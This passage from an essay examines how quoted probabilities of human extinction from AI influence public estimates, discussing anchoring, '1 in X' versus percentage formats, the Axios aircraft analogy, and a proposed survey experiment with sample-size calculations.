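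In terms of the formula, both groups gave the other side's figures a weight close to zero. But they had worked on their own estimates for months and knew that an equally qualified group disagreed. A survey respondent hears only one number from one source, so 0.3 is a more plausible guess for her weight than zero.

The starting estimates may also have changed since June 2023. The *Politico* poll of September 2026 measured views of the danger in words instead of percentages, so its results can't be used in the formula. If people's numerical estimates have risen, the researchers' 5% would lower the average more than it would have in 2023.

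### Percentages, odds and aircraft

The formula assumes that people have a probability in mind before anyone asks. Survey results in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on its tournament, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, cast doubt on that. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 among 912 college graduates was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer for extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million.

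The second estimate, 1 in 30 million, is 600,000 times lower than the first, 2%. Suppose a graduate hears that researchers say 5%, and gives their figure a weight of 0.3 and her own 0.7. If her real estimate was 2%, it should rise to 2.9%, a change she might hardly notice. If it was 1 in 30 million, it should rise to about 1.5%, roughly 450,000 times what it was. The researchers' figure could therefore change her mind slightly or completely, depending on which of her two answers was her real estimate.

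The follow-up introduced both a new response format and a set of examples. Several of the examples were tiny probabilities, which may have anchored people's answers. Readers who commented on the institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by giving the rare examples as percentages, or by asking for "1 in X" after everyday examples like 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. Together with the original percentage question and the original follow-up, these would make a four-version design. In experiments on other rare hazards, the response scale strongly affected people's estimates even when they saw comparison risks, so the format probably has some effect of its own.

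Researchers may be less prone than the public to mistakes about small numbers. Grace argues in the FAQ that an AI researcher who thought the risk was one in a million would have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher answers, while their answers should be lower if reflection exposed such a mistake. Her first argument defends the researchers' median fairly well, but it also implies that many of the people who told Elsey and Moss "1%", the public's most common answer, may have meant that extinction from AI is practically impossible.

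The format of a quoted probability can also change how people hear it. "5%", "1 in 20" and "5 in every 100" are the same probability, but one reader of the institute's announcement remarked that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low and a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds high. Phrases like "1 in 20" bring to mind twenty cases and one victim, which is natural for a medical treatment with many patients. There is only one human species, so readers have to imagine the other cases.

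*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing risks in the "1 in X" format, because readers may think a larger denominator means a larger risk. Someone who reads that the median researcher says 1 in 20 and Hinton says between 1 in 10 and 1 in 5 could conclude that Hinton is less worried. Stating each figure in two formats, for example as 5% and 5 in every 100, makes misreading less likely.

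Comparing AI with aircraft changes the context for a probability as well as its format. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. A 10% risk seems shockingly high because people know that planes almost always land safely, but they have no such baseline for superintelligence. The comparison also implies a standard for acceptable risk, because nobody would certify that aircraft.

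The comparison adds this argument to the number, so it should raise concern and support for regulation more than it raises people's estimates of the probability. Axios also notes that, inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. A passenger would read the same figure as a measured failure rate. A survey could test for this misunderstanding by asking people how they think the researchers arrived at their number.

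### Separating anchoring from learning

None of the experiments on AI warnings described in earlier sections varied a quoted probability by itself. Wilson's text about worried experts quoted a probability, but every reader saw the same figure.

An experiment that separates anchoring from learning needs at least two numbers and several ways of introducing them. Individual answers to the AI Impacts survey would work well. They are public and range from 0% to 100%, so researchers can truthfully quote a low one and a high one, such as 5% and 50%. A control group would see no figure, and every other participant would see one of the two, introduced in one of three ways.

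| How the survey introduces 5% or 50% | What could move people's estimates |
|---|---|
| As the answer of an AI researcher to a 2023 survey | Anchoring, the sense that someone has made an estimate, and the researcher's expertise |
| As "one answer to this question" | Anchoring and the sense that someone has made an estimate |
| As a number that a computer has just drawn at random | Anchoring alone |

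To make sure people notice the figure, the survey would first ask everyone outside the control group whether the true probability is higher or lower, as Tversky and Kahneman did. Within each row, the weight is the gap between the two groups' average estimates divided by the 45 points between the two figures. If the random number has as much weight as the researcher's answer, people are anchoring. If the researcher's answer has more weight than the same figure without a name, expertise adds to the figure's influence. If the unattributed figure has as much weight as the researcher's and both have more than the random number, people probably assume that any estimate in print comes from someone competent, which is one possible reason why labels have so little effect.

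Suppose that the researcher's answer has a weight of 0.30 and the random number 0.15. The two figures would then produce gaps of 13.5 and 6.75 points, and the experiment would have to detect the 6.75-point difference between those gaps. Comparing two differences takes twice as many people per group as comparing two averages. If the public's answers vary about as much as the researchers' did, with a standard deviation of 23 points, an 80% chance of detection takes about

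n = 31.4 × 23² / 6.75² ≈ 365

people per group, or roughly 2,600 in seven groups. Using the survey's median and mean, 5% and 16.2%, would be more faithful to what newspapers print, but those figures are so close together that each group would need about 5,900 people.

An eighth group could read that half of the researchers answered 5% or less and about one in twenty answered 70% or more. Comparing this group with a ninth that read only the median would show whether people give a figure less weight when they know how much the experts disagree.

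Measuring participants' own estimates a few days before they see the quoted probability would show whose estimates change. The model predicts that seeing "5%" raises the estimates of people who start near zero and lowers those of most others, a pattern that the average change would not show.

The survey should also include questions that don't ask for a percentage, because an anchor may change the number people type without changing what they think. If people who saw "50%" give higher probabilities but are no more concerned, and don't rank AI any higher among threats such as nuclear war and pandemics, the figure has probably changed only how they use the scale. Half the participants would answer the concern and ranking questions before giving their probability, so that their own number couldn't influence those answers. Repeating all the questions a month later, without quoting any figure,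 would show whether the effect of the researcher's estimate had lasted longer than the effect of the random one.
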